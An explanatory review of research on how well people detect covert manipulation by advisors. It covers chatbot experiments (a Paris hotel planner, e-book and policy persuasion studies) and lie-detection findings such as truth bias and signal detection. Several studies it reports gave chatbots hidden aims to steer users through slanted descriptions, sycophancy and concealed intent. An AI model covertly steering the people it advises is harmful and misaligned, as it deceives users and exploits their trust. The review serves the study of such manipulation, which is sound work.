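# How Well People Detect Subtle Manipulation by an Advisor They Rely On

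## What counts as detecting manipulation, and how is it measured?

An advisor is any person or AI system, such as a broker, doctor or chatbot, whose recommendation someone uses in making their own decision. Some advisors steer people for reasons they do not disclose. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have tried to measure how often people notice. Their figures range from nearly zero to well over half, and much of that variation comes from differences in what each team counted as noticing.

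Take a chatbot that recommends a hotel. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris with one. When the conversation reached lodging, the chatbot described one hotel warmly, over two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and gave the other a single plain sentence. Both hotels were real, they stood near each other, and participants could open the Google listing for each. The hotel with the warm description had the lower rating and the higher price. The researchers had written the favouritism into instructions that participants could not see; in a commercial product, a commission could do the same job. Of the 30 participants who got no help in spotting the slant, half chose the dearer, worse-rated hotel. (That figure alone does not show how hard the chatbot pulled, because no group saw the two hotels described evenly.)

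Whether any of these travellers detected the steering depends on what counts as detection. One might click a flag beside the message. Another might not flag it but later agree, when asked in a survey, that the chatbot had seemed a little keen. Someone who chose the other hotel because it was cheaper would have avoided being steered, but would not have detected the steering, because they never suspected anything.

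### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, the broadest term, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Much of it is harmless, such as rational persuasion, in which an advisor is open about what they are arguing for and offers reasons the listener can check. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or bypassing the person's reasoning, whether or not anything said is false. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), and the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) both nest the terms this way, but some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind.

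The hotel chatbot might have been deceptive without lying. "A boutique gem" is an opinion, and the plain sentence about the other hotel could be accurate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes broad agreement that deception depends on the intention to give someone a belief the sender thinks is false, and true statements can create such a belief.

Critics dispute both parts of the definition of manipulation: that it is covert and that it gets round a person's reasoning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient. A guilt trip, for example, can be obvious and still work. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) accommodates such cases by distinguishing influence that bypasses reason, outside the person's awareness, from influence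 that counters reason by stirring feelings the person knows they are having. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that the test of getting round someone's reasoning is both too broad and too narrow. People accept much ordinary testimony without consciously reasoning about it, for example, but few would call testimony manipulation.

The dispute affects measurement because, if manipulation had to be hidden from the victim, anyone who noticed it would by definition not be a victim, and the detection rate would always be zero. Experimenters avoid this by labeling a conversation manipulative when they have given the advisor a concealed aim, regardless of what the other person thinks of the conversation.

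It is also easier to agree on the advisor's aim than on the advisor's tactics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators independently read samples of chatbot conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 on how far the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive (though over only 17 conversations) and 0.47 on which tactic a given message used.

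Manipulation is subtler when what the person sees contains less evidence of it. Any sentence in the hotel message could appear in honest advice, but the comparison is slanted. Experimenters choose how subtle to make the manipulation, which affects their results. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 pilot users and found that their first manipulative chatbot was often blunt enough for people to see through unaided, so they made it subtler for the main experiment. Detection can also be partial, as when one pilot user sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

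Manipulation is harder to detect when a person relies on the advisor. Participants in lie-detection experiments judge a stranger's statement and need nothing from it, whereas a person consulting an advisor wants an answer, often cannot check it easily, and receives the steering mixed with real help. Participants in the Paris experiment also researched a work presentation with the chatbot, and only ten of its 28 messages over the two tasks contained a scripted attempt to steer them. An advisor in conversation also learns what the person cares about and can tailor its persuasion accordingly. Some of the steering even feels like good service. For example, one of the five kinds that Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted was sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when this is not warranted.

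### Four ways of measuring detection

Lie-detection research relies heavily on forced judgments, in which participants watch or read a series of statements, commonly half of them lies, and must call each one true or false. Participants therefore know there are lies to find. They can't abstain, so their guesses count as judgments, and someone guessing at random will catch about half the lies.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with an AI advisor that came close to this design. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, a model since superseded. The assistant had instructions to favour one of the books. Participants knew that it served a hypothetical seller who preferred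 to sell some books over others. Afterwards they had to say whether it had tried to influence their choice, with a bonus for being right, and 61% said yes.

The study's design helps explain this high rate, because the briefing suggested a motive for steering and the question itself raised the suspicion. Every participant had talked to an assistant that steered, so someone who always suspects steering would have answered correctly. Still, 96% of those who said yes also named the right book, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so their accusations were not mere guesswork. The answers don't show how many people suspected steering during the conversation and how many did so only when the question made them look back.

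Flagging single messages is harder, because people have to pick out a particular message while busy with something else and then act. Any steered message they don't flag counts as a miss. In the hotel experiment, every chatbot message had a flag icon. Across all five groups, most of which received some form of warning or training, 80% of participants never flagged a steered message, and the average participant flagged about 6% of them. The detection rate is therefore 20% if one counts people who flagged at least one steered message, but about 6% if one counts messages.

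A survey question asked afterwards depends less on participants' attention and more on their memory and the question's wording. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked the same participants to rate how present manipulative patterns had been, from 1 to 7. People who had received no warning averaged 3.5, a little below the midpoint. Those ratings could produce almost any detection rate, depending on how high a rating must be to count as detection. The rate also depends on what a correct answer must include. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some of them with a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles. The researchers then asked whether participants had perceived any bias and, if so, which products it favoured. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to persuade but not to hide the fact, 22.3%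 reported bias. The study's "detection accuracy" for that group is lower, at 17.9%, because it also requires naming the right products, and the products they named were correct 80.1% of the time. With a chatbot instructed to conceal its intent, 14.6% reported bias and detection accuracy was 9.5%, so reading the second figure as the share who noticed something understates that share by about a third.

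The remaining method is to count the people who voice suspicion without being asked. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems and one of three AI agents: a neutral one, one with a hidden objective, or one with a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Some participants volunteered in their feedback that they suspected ulterior motives. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those whose agent had only a hidden objective did so, as did 28.9% of those whose agent also had the tactics. Counting such remarks understates suspicion, because people must think it worth mentioning and put it into words, but it avoids prompting suspicion with a leading question.

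Researchers call detection prompted when someone has asked people to look for manipulation, and unprompted when nobody has raised the possibility. Detection with a flag icon falls somewhere in between, because users can see that there may be something to flag but nobody has pointed to a particular message. When people get everyday advice, detection is mostly unprompted. The experiments also differed in their chatbots, tasks and briefings, so the gap between 61% and 13% is not purely an effect of differences in prompting.

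### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Nearly all the figures so far are hit rates (the share of manipulative cases that people flag as manipulative) or similar measures. A hit rate alone cannot separate skill from general suspicion. That also requires the false alarm rate, the share of honest cases that people wrongly flag. Signal detection theory combines the two rates.

Imagine 100 conversations with advisors, 50 manipulative and 50 honest. Three readers go through all of them and flag the ones they think manipulative.

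| Reader | Manipulative flagged (of 50) | Honest flagged (of 50) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 35 | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Ben | 35 | 5 | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| Carla | 20 | 1 | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | +1.2 |

Anna and Ben have the same hit rate. But Anna flags honest advisors nearly as readily as manipulative ones, and Ben rarely does. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", captures the difference:

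d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For Ben, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8. For Anna, d′ is 0.52 − 0.25, or about 0.3.

Every conversation leaves a reader with some amount of suspicion. Manipulative conversations leave more on average than honest ones, but the bell curves showing suspicion for the two kinds overlap. The distance between the peaks of the curves is d′. When d′ is zero, the reader cannot tell manipulative conversations from honest ones.

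A reader also needs a threshold, the amount of suspicion at which she will flag a conversation as manipulative. Her response bias is where she sets that threshold, and it reflects her general readiness to answer "honest" or "manipulative". One common measure is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which is zero for a reader who favors neither answer, negative for one who leans towards "manipulative" and positive for one who leans towards "honest". Carla separates the two kinds of conversation exactly as well as Ben, but she misses 30 of the 50 manipulative ones because she needs strong evidence before she flags one. She judged 79 conversations honest when only 50 were, a tendency psychologists call truth bias.

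The difference matters when choosing a monitor, a person whose suspicions or reports others rely on to reveal a bad advisor. Carla could catch more manipulation by lowering her threshold, though she would also make some false accusations, while changing Anna's threshold would not improve her detection much.

The example splits cases evenly between honest and manipulative for simplicity. In ordinary advice, the base rate (the share of all cases that are manipulative) may be far lower. In principle, the base rate does not affect d′, but it does affect the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged case is manipulative.

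Real experiments often leave part of this table blank. Werner and colleagues had no group with an honest assistant, so their 61% has no matching false alarm rate. Sabour and colleagues included a neutral agent, and in their emotional scenarios 2.5% of people remarked on its hidden motives, against 8.1% and 9.7% for the two manipulative agents. This gives a d′ of 0.6 or 0.7, but the estimate is unreliable because 2.5% of a group of about 40 is one person, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the financial scenarios, nobody suspected the neutral agent. Because z(0%) is minus infinity, d′ there depends on the small number the analyst substitutes for zero.

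The hotel experiment's quality check provides a benchmark for detection. Two of the researchers, working from written definitions and without knowing which messages carried a scripted steer, each recognised 45 of 51 steered messages and wrongly flagged 2 of 99 neutral ones. This gives a d′ of about 3.2, so the messages contained enough evidence to detect most of the steering. However, the coders had designed the study and, unlike the participants, were not trying to book a hotel.

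### Tactics, change and noticing

Researchers who study manipulative advice measure three quantities that readers easily confuse: the tactics an advisor uses, the change in the person's belief or choice, and whether the person noticed the manipulation. One measure of change is compliance, which means choosing what the advisor was steering towards. For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advisor's figure as a fraction of the initial gap. If someone values a flat at 200,000, hears 300,000 from an advisor and settles on 250,000, they have moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. A change in belief or choice doesn't show that the person failed to notice the manipulation, since people can notice a push and still go along with it.

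If manipulative tactics predicted changes in people's views and behavior, researchers could count tactics in transcripts, which is much cheaper than running an experiment on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements and recorded an initial view. About a third then talked to a model that had a covert goal and was instructed to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions about cues, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest used no AI and read a set of cards that were also slanted to one side. Everyone then recorded a final view and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition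 or staking bonus money on an investment.

A second language model counted cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model not told to. No policy outcome differed significantly between the two models. Compared with reading the cards, the odds of a participant switching to the model's side were 2.1 times as high with the model told to use cues and 1.8 times as high with the other.

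The result varied by topic. Telling the model to manipulate did change beliefs more on one of two measures in finance, and on both in health. But the team counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is hard to say whether the cues caused the difference. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. The causation could run the other way if the model appeals to guilt when a participant is already resisting. The cue counts are also unreliable on borderline cases, where the judge model was right 57% of the time, compared with about 95% on clear examples.

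Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in their PUPPET study, named after its taxonomy of manipulation. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain bring an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, to a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot either had a hidden incentive, which was harmful or well-meant, or was neutral. Each of these three versions ran with and without a profile of the participant, making six conditions. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting shifts in either direction.

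The researchers then used a language model to apply several published methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language to all the conversations. The results barely correlated with how far people moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). A general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.14, which is still weak.

The comparison is a little unfair because the detectors were judged against how far beliefs moved in any direction, including in the neutral conditions. People also change their minds after honest conversations, so even a perfect detector of manipulation would not necessarily track that number. The steering did have an effect, as participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. But the detectors could not predict how far anyone had moved.

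Neither study gives a detection rate for its participants. Shen and colleagues asked people how manipulative the chatbot had been, in the sense of pushing them towards a hidden incentive, but did not report the answers. Akbulut and colleagues asked less directly, by having people rate how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. In the policy conversations, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.7 for the model that was not told to use manipulative cues and 3.5 for the model that was. Both averages are on the agreeing side of the midpoint, even though both models were instructed to argue for one side.

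## How well do people tell lies from truth when they are asked to?

Psychologists have run lie-detection experiments since at least 1941, so there is far more evidence on whether people can recognise deception when they are looking for it than there is on manipulative chatbots. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard reference, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. It includes only judgments made on the spot, without training or a polygraph, by people who did not know the speaker.

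In a typical experiment, about 40 people, usually students, each watched 16 video clips of a minute or less and judged whether the speaker in each clip was lying or telling the truth. Every clip showed a different speaker. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies.

Judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If lies are the cases to catch, the hit rate is 47% and the false alarm rate is 39%, which gives

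d′ = z(47%) − z(39%) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.2

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group that had the necessary figures, and got an average of 0.24. Either way, the average judge does slightly worse than Anna in the earlier example, whose d′ was 0.3. Unlike Anna, the judges leaned towards trust, calling 57% of statements true, with a response bias of about +0.2.

Bond and DePaulo put the judges' advantage over chance at about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than some 60% of the effects social psychologists study. But this measure compares the advantage with the spread of scores among judges, so it is a poor guide to how many mistakes they make. Unaided judgment is still only a little better than a coin flip for deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

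Accuracy also varies little from study to study. Bond and DePaulo estimated a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points after allowing for chance. Judges vary more in how readily they call statements lies. Groups that caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths, so a high hit rate usually meant that the judges accused people more readily. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, attribute this readiness to which mistake people think is worse. Wrongly accusing a friend can end the friendship, whereas a police officer may think it worse to believe a liar. Making judges more afraid of being fooled should therefore raise both their hit rate and their false alarm rate without improving their d′.

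### Weak cues or wrong cues?

One popular explanation for the low accuracy is that judges look for the wrong things. People of every culture, religion and language believe that liars avoid eye contact, but liars do so no more than anyone else (Levine, 2018). The other is that liars show few signs of lying, whatever the judge looks for.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations with the lens model, a method for studying judgments that rest on imperfect clues, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. In its simplified form, the model treats accuracy as the product of three correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

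accuracy = predictability × consistency × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Predictability is how well a set of observable cues predicts whether someone is lying. Consistency is how well such cues predict the judge's verdict. Match is how closely the two predictions agree, that is, whether judges get suspicious at the cues that actually accompany lying.

If judges had perfect knowledge of the cues, the match would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only to 0.23. If they also applied that knowledge with perfect consistency, accuracy would reach 0.36, the most these cues allow. In the other subjects studied with the lens model, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If lying were that predictable, judges with their present habits would score about 0.47.

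The match of 0.93 is the least certain of these numbers. Hartwig and Bond inferred it by dividing the accuracy by the other two figures, assuming that the part of lying the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain. If the two are related as strongly as is usual in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges could then gain more from better knowledge, but weak cues would still limit their accuracy most.

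The match can be this good even though people are wrong about eye contact, because they hardly use it. Eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with judges' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for seeming ambivalent and 0.59 for seeming incompetent. Across 57 cues, Hartwig and Bond found none that judges took as a sign of lying when it was a sign of honesty, or the reverse. Judges mostly overrated the cues, since the average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with being judged a liar and 0.09 with being one.

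This helps explain why teaching people the right cues has done so little. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, training in bogus cues and training in real ones both improved judges' performance slightly, perhaps because any training makes people try harder. Similarly, *I Told You So!*, a study of 246 people who judged autobiographical statements, links accurate beliefs about verbal cues to recognising truths, but not to recognising lies.

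Software also has trouble with weak cues. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), programs that analyse language sometimes beat human judges, but rarely by enough for researchers to give up on human judgment. In one set of tests, accuracy was nearly 80% for statements from real trials but only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Language models also showed a substantial truth bias when researchers told them the sample's actual proportion of lies to truths. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) addresses the same problem.

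### Good judges and credible speakers

If cues to deception are weak, even a gifted observer will struggle to detect lies. In 2008 Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, on differences between individuals, which Hartwig and Bond summarise as showing that people barely differ in their ability to detect deceit. Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying, and the verdict depends more on who is speaking than on who is judging.

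In Hartwig and Bond's data, judges were more inclined to believe people with baby faces. They were also much more inclined to believe people who seemed competent (the correlation between seeming competent and being called a liar was −0.59), although seeming competent had almost no relation to actually lying (−0.02, from only three studies with 90 speakers). People look for competence when they choose an advisor, and they may also take it as a sign of honesty.

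People also cannot tell when their own judgment is good. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that found almost no correlation (0.04) between judges' confidence and their accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 50 Italian volunteers each watched ten interviews from a set of 20. More confident judges were more often right when the interviewee was telling the truth, but more often wrong when the interviewee was lying.

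With only 20 interviewees, this result could partly depend on who was on the tapes. But it fits another finding from the meta-analysis. Hartwig and Bond report that judges felt more confident after hearing a truth than after hearing a lie, regardless of which they thought it was. People may feel slightly uneasy about a lie without acting on it. A user who says "I'm sure this advisor is honest" therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the judgment itself.

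### Getting better evidence

Hartwig and Bond conclude that it makes more sense to get clearer cues from the speaker than to train the judge. One way is to compare what the speaker says with facts the judge already has. In a mock theft they describe, every participant touched a briefcase, and the liars also stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the participant's fingerprints were on the case, guilty and innocent people both gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and judges could not tell them apart. When the interviewer asked whether the participant had seen or touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, liars often denied having been near it. Judges could then see that the denial contradicted the evidence, and no longer had to rely on the liars' manner.

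The method works only if the judge knows something that the speaker doesn't realise the judge knows. People usually consult an advisor because the advisor knows more than they do. They can still look things up, as the travellers in the Paris experiment could by opening the hotels' Google listings. But the listings could not have contradicted the chatbot's description of a hotel as "a boutique gem", because that is an opinion.

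Other researchers have tried to make lying harder. In one experiment, interviewers asked people to tell their story in reverse order, expecting liars to struggle more because they already have to keep an invented story straight. The differences between liars and truth-tellers grew, and judges became more accurate. Hartwig and Bond also cite Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010), who use strategic questioning to draw out more revealing answers.

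Later evidence on the mental-effort approach is less encouraging. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that put the approach's accuracy at 60%. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures, lowers the estimate to 55%, barely above the 54% people achieve without help.

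Verschuere and colleagues propose the simpler method of judging a statement only by how detailed it is. Most behavioral cues are so weak that liars and truth-tellers overlap by about 96% on a typical one, but liars do tend to give fewer details. Specialists also favour this cue. In a survey reported in BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, 72% of experts agreed that liars give fewer details.

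In two of the team's nine studies, with 338 participants between them, people read students' accounts of what they had been doing on campus. The truthful students described what they had done. The others had just staged the theft of an exam and were inventing an alibi. Readers who rated truthfulness, on a scale from −100 to +100, gave the truths an average of 27 and the lies 25. Readers who rated only the amount of detail gave the truths 37 and the lies 15. The team then averaged the ratings of each statement and sorted the statements with a cut-off taken from the other study. Ratings of detail sorted 65% to 67% of them correctly, and ratings of truthfulness 50% to 52%. (These percentages come from pooled opinions, so a single reader would probably do worse.)

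The best result came from live interviews. Four interviewers scored 44 people from 0 to 10 for detail and believed anyone who scored six or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars. That is a d′ of about 1.8, the same as Ben's in the earlier example and far above the usual 0.2. However, the study included only 21 liars.

The team also compared judging by detail alone with judging by a list of four cues that included detail. In one study, accuracy was 59% with detail alone and 54% with the list. In another, which gave the detail-only group an explicit decision rule, accuracy was 66% with detail alone and 59% with the list. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Accuracy was 64.2% with the list, 67% with detail alone and the explicit rule, and 62.4%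 with detail alone and no rule, slightly lower than with the list.

Zickfeld and Elbæk count the explicit-rule result as a successful replication. By their own Bayesian analysis, however, the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the single cue helped as if it made no difference, which is hardly any evidence that it helped. The accuracy itself replicated better, with all three groups scoring above 60%, so directing people to the content of a statement may help whether they consider one feature or four. The replication can't settle this, because it had no group that judged without guidance.

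Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) report that investigators find detail hard to use because they cannot count details during an interview and do not know how many an honest person should give. The 0-to-10 score avoids the counting, but a cut-off of six that works for students describing a recent errand may not work for a customer describing a car accident. Verschuere and colleagues note that the participants lied on instruction, and that liars with more at stake might pad their stories with invented details.

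Detail has a more basic limitation as a cue for judging advice. It worked for accounts of past events, where an honest speaker can draw on memory and a liar has to make things up. A recommendation usually doesn't describe a remembered event, so a broker can describe a bad fund in as much detail as a good one, and a chatbot can generate any amount of detail about either. If users learned to trust detail, a manipulative advisor would only have to supply more of it.

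### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Critics have long argued that these experiments reveal little about real deception, because the liars have nothing to lose and the judges just watch a tape. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies that could harm children, and that accuracy in all these studies stays within a few percentage points of 50%.

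In controlled comparisons, people who spoke with the liar were about as accurate at telling lies from truth as people who only watched, but they were more trusting. Across all the studies, judges called 65% of statements true when they talked with the speaker and 56% when they watched the speaker talk with someone else. If this carries over to advice, talking with an advisor makes people less suspicious but no better at detecting lies.

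Bond and DePaulo raise a stronger objection to the experiments, which is that judges must decide at once, know nothing about the speaker's motives and cannot make inquiries. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they seldom mention the liar's behavior at the time. They usually say they learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. The 54% figure therefore measures how well people can judge a statement from the speaker's words and manner. It may considerably understate how many lies people eventually discover, though they may discover them too late, after they have bought the fund or booked the hotel.

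### From lies to advice

Seeing the speaker adds little to judges' small advantage over chance. Bond and DePaulo found accuracy of 50.5% with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both, and people who read transcripts did about as well as those who had sound. Users of a text chatbot therefore lose little by not seeing a face. Judges found planned lies somewhat harder to detect than spontaneous ones, and a company that wants its chatbot to favour a product can plan the pitch in advance.

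Human liars may be nervous, have tense voices or lack detailed memories of what they describe, but there is no obvious reason to expect a language model's false statements to show signs of these problems. People are also poor at recognising AI-generated material. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers, found that they identify deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings or images that pass for real ones, at about chance level. Someone consulting a chatbot faces a different task, because they already know that a machine is producing the words and need to decide whether to believe them.

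Half the statements in the standard experiment are lies, a proportion with no counterpart in ordinary advice. This design is so common that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with its implications in mind. When half the statements were lies, 56% of judges' accusations were correct. If only one advisor in ten were lying, and people judged advisors as they judge speakers in the laboratory, then out of 100 advisors they would accuse about 5 of the 10 liars and 35 of the 90 honest ones. Only one accusation in eight would be correct. Overall accuracy would still rise to about 60%, because people lean towards trust and most of the advisors would be honest.

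Participants in these studies are also told to look for lies. Someone asking a doctor or a chatbot for advice gets no such warning and may never consider whether the advice is honest. Bond and DePaulo found that people called 57% of statements true, but they suspect that people are more trusting in daily life, where they accept much of what they hear without reflection.

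## Why do people seldom become suspicious unprompted?

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues in his truth-default theory that people normally take what they hear as honest without asking themselves whether it is. In this truth-default state, the choice between "honest" and "lying" doesn't come to mind. This goes further than truth bias, which laboratory studies measure in people who have to make that choice.

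In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, an overview on his website, Levine says he first attributed truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful. Most people are honest most of the time, and nobody could hold a conversation while checking every sentence. The drawback is that people occasionally believe a liar.

### What makes people suspicious

People stop believing by default when something triggers suspicion. In Levine's theory, the triggers include a visible motive to deceive, an inconsistent story, a conflict with facts the listener knows, and a warning from someone else. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deceptive communication in autism, says that a strong enough trigger should make the listener suspend belief and examine the message. If she finds too little evidence of deception, she goes back to believing. She concludes that the speaker is lying only if her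 suspicion passes a further threshold. A lie can therefore succeed whether or not the listener examines it.

An unwarned traveller in the Paris hotel experiment had few triggers for suspicion. The warm description contradicted nothing else the chatbot had told her. The hotel's lower rating might have made her doubt the recommendation, but she had to look it up, and someone who trusts an advisor has little reason to check.

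Knowing that someone has a motive to lie does not always make people suspicious. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment with three statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no background information believed all three. Participants who learned of a possible motive to lie were more doubtful, but not when the statement was of high quality. If the same holds for advice, customers could believe a well-made pitch even when they know the salesperson earns a commission.

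Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, estimates that people catch almost no lies as they hear them unless something prompts them. His favourite example is that real participants in psychology experiments almost never suspect a research assistant who is posing as another participant. He bases this on his experience as a researcher rather than a count, and experimenters take care to make the impostor convincing.

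Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore measured unprompted suspicion more directly. They had people watch one of six video clips and list their thoughts. The clips included lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an exaggerated satire of one. The researchers searched the lists by computer for words about deception and found little sign of disbelief, except in response to the satire. Such a search misses doubts that people kept to themselves or expressed in other words. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) also reports that people seldom assess honesty spontaneously.

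In some conversations with AI, the rate of unprompted suspicion is higher than "close to zero." Participants in a study by Sabour and colleagues volunteered suspicions about a financial agent about twice as often when it used psychological tactics as when it had only a hidden objective. Levine's theory would predict this difference if the tactics gave people something to be suspicious of.

### Finding out later

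In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered and how they had done it. According to *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023), the students caught only 14.9% of the lies as they were being told. About 60% took more than a day to come out, and about 40% took more than a week. Students mainly found out from other people (32%), physical evidence (18%) or unsolicited confessions (8%), and sometimes from a combination of sources. People can't recall lies they never uncovered, so they presumably catch fewer than 14.9% of all lies on the spot.

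Behaviour may play a larger part than these figures suggest. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students in Spain how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Of the 26 who described one particular lie, 81% mentioned the liar's behaviour and 73% mentioned outside information, such as evidence or a confession. When asked about lies in general, all 26 had named behaviour and only 19% had named outside information. Their experience therefore differed from their beliefs mainly in how often outside information played a part. Odd behaviour might prompt someone to look for the evidence that later confirms the lie. However, the first questionnaire, about lies in general, may have put behaviour in the students' minds.

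Slanted advice is less likely than an ordinary lie to be discovered later. If someone lies about where they spent the evening, a friend may mention seeing them elsewhere. But a traveller who follows a chatbot's slanted advice and books the more expensive, worse-rated hotel may have a pleasant enough stay and never learn what the other hotel was like. She encounters nothing that contradicts the chatbot, and no third party knows that it was steering her.

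### How the share of lies changes accuracy

People are better at recognising truths than lies, a difference that Levine and his colleagues call the veracity effect. It means that a person's overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements they hear are true. Hee Sun Park and Levine put this into a formula in 2001:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

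With Bond and DePaulo's figures of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, a judge who hears nine true statements in ten should be right about 60% of the time:

0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6%

If only one statement in ten is true, the figure drops to about 48%:

0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 47% = 48.4%

The judge has the same skill in both cases. The formula also shows why believing by default can serve people well. Someone who believes every statement will be right about all the truths and wrong about all the lies, so their accuracy equals the share of statements that are true.

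| Share of statements that are true | Accuracy of the laboratory judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 10% |

When most people are honest, someone who believes everything is much more accurate than someone who tries to tell lies from truths, even though the believer catches no lies. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a person would notice a manipulative advisor.

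The formula assumes that people's rates of believing truths and of believing lies stay the same however common lies are. Levine and three colleagues tested this in 2006 by varying the proportion of honest messages, and accuracy rose roughly linearly with that proportion. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) summarises the later experiments, some of which let judges interact with the speaker. In these experiments too, changing the proportion of lies changed how often judges were right but not how readily they believed. People evidently did not realise from the messages alone that they were hearing more lies.

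Suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel. Suppose that suspicion raises accuracy on lies from 47% to 57% and lowers accuracy on truths from 61% to 51%. Overall accuracy stays at 54% if half the statements are lies, but falls from about 60% to about 52% if nine in ten are true.

In 2020, Mariëlle Stel and colleagues found that inducing distrust led participants to rate truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Stel and van Dijk defend the finding in *Response* (2021). The team attributes it partly to greater reliance on false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that they blink more or avert their eyes. Levine doubts this explanation because these cues are nearly unrelated to lying, so judges who rely on them should do about as well as chance, not far worse. He suspects that the speakers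 were unusual, with some honest people who seemed shifty and some smooth liars, which can easily happen in a small sample.

### A default or an informed guess?

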